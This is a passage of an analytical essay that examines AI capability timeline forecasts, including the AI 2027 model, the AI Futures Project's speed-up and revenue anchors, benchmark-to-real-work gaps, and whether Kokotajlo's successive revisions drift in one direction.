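The model behind *AI 2027* also used time horizons, and much of the criticism concerned how it handled a possible upward bend in the trend. With median settings, it forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027 if the trend bent upward and in September 2028 if it didn't.

Under the bending formula, if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, even infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite within 40 months from any starting point. Suppose the best AI of late 2025 had managed only 27 seconds instead of 27 minutes. That would delay the forecast date of a one-year horizon by two years under the steady trend, but by only five months under the bending trend. The bending forecast barely depends on how good AI is now, so it loses much of the benefit of measuring current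 ability.

Lifland released a revised version in June 2025, but a critic who wrote a long critique thought it answered only some of the objections. The *AI 2027* team replied to complaints about the slope by pointing out that they had allowed for the faster trend since 2024, a further bend in the trend, and help from AI systems that aren't yet superhuman coders. By December they had found a bug in how the code for that last part interpolated AI's contribution to research between the present and the superhuman coder. The code also left out diminishing returns. The new model corrected both problems and kept the bend.

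*AI 2027* used a second method, which forecast when AI would master a benchmark and then added time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work. In *Comments on AI 2027*, a critic objects that this approach has a poor record, because people discover new gaps once AI has closed the ones they listed. Missing those gaps would make the forecast too early. The reply accepts the warning and compares it to when people thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess, but says it was clearer with earlier benchmarks that solving them was nowhere near enough. This distinction is fair, but it doesn't help estimate the gaps nobody has noticed yet.

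### Speed-up and revenue as anchors

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two anchors because it had lost some confidence in horizons. Its favourite is coding speed-up, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. This gives

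$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

or about May 2028. The threshold is easier to guess than a horizon, but the present value is much harder to measure.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (roughly Kokotajlo's lower limit) | 5 months | April 2030 |
| 2 (his median) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
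| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey in April) | 5 months | September 2027 |

Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work probably make this anchor's forecasts too early. In a 2025 METR trial described in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks, with AI use randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Afterwards they thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had added 19%. Their estimate implied a speed-up of 1.25, while the true value was 0.84, and the formula gives no answer for values below one.

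By October 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a 12-fold speed-up. Together with the fourfold speed-up in April's survey, that implies a doubling time of a little over three months and an automated coder around January 2027. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. If people always exaggerate by the same factor, the growth rate is still right and only the level is wrong. A threefold exaggeration would then make the forecast about eight months too early at Kokotajlo's doubling time.

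A forecaster using the revenue anchor assumes that a leading AI company's revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecaster then guesses what a company's revenue would be when it first has an automated coder. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year, so a guess ten times too high makes the forecast date about 1.3 years too late.

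Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog raised two problems with using revenue to forecast AI progress. Some of the revenue comes from trial projects and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers, so it can rise without any improvement in AI and make the forecast too early. Competition between companies can hold prices down while abilities keep improving, which makes the forecast too late.

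### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that are easy to score. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks whose results are especially easy and cheap to check. It puts the horizon at a third to a half of METR's on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies.

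At a four-month doubling time, a gap of two to three times delays the forecast date by four to six months. A constant gap is a level error, so it causes no further delay, and it causes none at all if the forecaster has already allowed for it by setting a longer required horizon. Redwood Research sees no rapid growth in the gap, while Naam thinks it is widening. If he is right, the delay will grow over time, as it would with any error in a growth rate.

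AI may fall further short in work that depends on judgment. In the case studies by AI as Normal Technology, agents were competent at running experiments but bad at choosing which hypotheses to pursue. The AI Futures Model separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose experiments and learn from them. Weak research taste should therefore delay an AI that replaces researchers more than it delays an automated coder.

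One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* reaches a more favourable verdict, based on trials of Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, on a wide range of jobs. One job was to launch a business, for which the model screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments. The review calls the model "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but says it is still well below human level on parts of many tasks. One user's impressions are weak evidence about how often the model would meet an employer's standard.

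### Do the revisions keep going one way?

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts every few months, so readers can check them for a pattern. The table shows Kokotajlo's median forecasts for the automated coder and for the superhuman AI researcher, which could replace a company's entire research staff.

| Update | Automated coder | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 or 2030 | 2031 |
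| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Not given |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Not given | 2027 |

Before this, the dates had been moving later. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2027 when work on *AI 2027* began and 2028 when it came out. He pushed it back again in December, explaining in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

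Three revisions since then have all moved the forecast earlier, and the predicted arrival of a superhuman AI researcher is now about four years sooner than it was eleven months before. Three revisions in the same direction could be chance. But a median should drift later as time passes, because each month without the event rules out the earliest dates, so a run of earlier revisions is slightly more suspicious than a run of later ones.

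Kokotajlo also may not have fully updated his December forecast. He wrote that month that he had private information pointing to shorter timelines and expected his next revision to shorten them. If he could predict the direction, he arguably should have made some of the change in December. His forecast would be consistent, though, if he thought a small shift to earlier dates was likely and a large shift to later dates was possible. He had also moved every date in the model a year later, partly out of caution, and the April revision more than reversed this.

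The change in November is harder to attribute to habit. It came mainly from METR's report, which drew on models that Anthropic hadn't released. According to KSL, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, so outsiders who relied on it would have expected too little. Even informed people were surprised. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Zvi, who wrote the piece, was not surprised and points out that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier.

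The latest update, which Lifland and colleagues published on 10 November, may have gone too far the other way. Besides the filtered simulations that point to February 2027, it uses several simple extrapolations:

| What the method extends | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| AI's contribution to research per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
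| Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods rely heavily on recent data from a single company. METR notes that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it is. Both would make the new dates too early, though further automation of research could make them too late. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and had little confidence in that conclusion.
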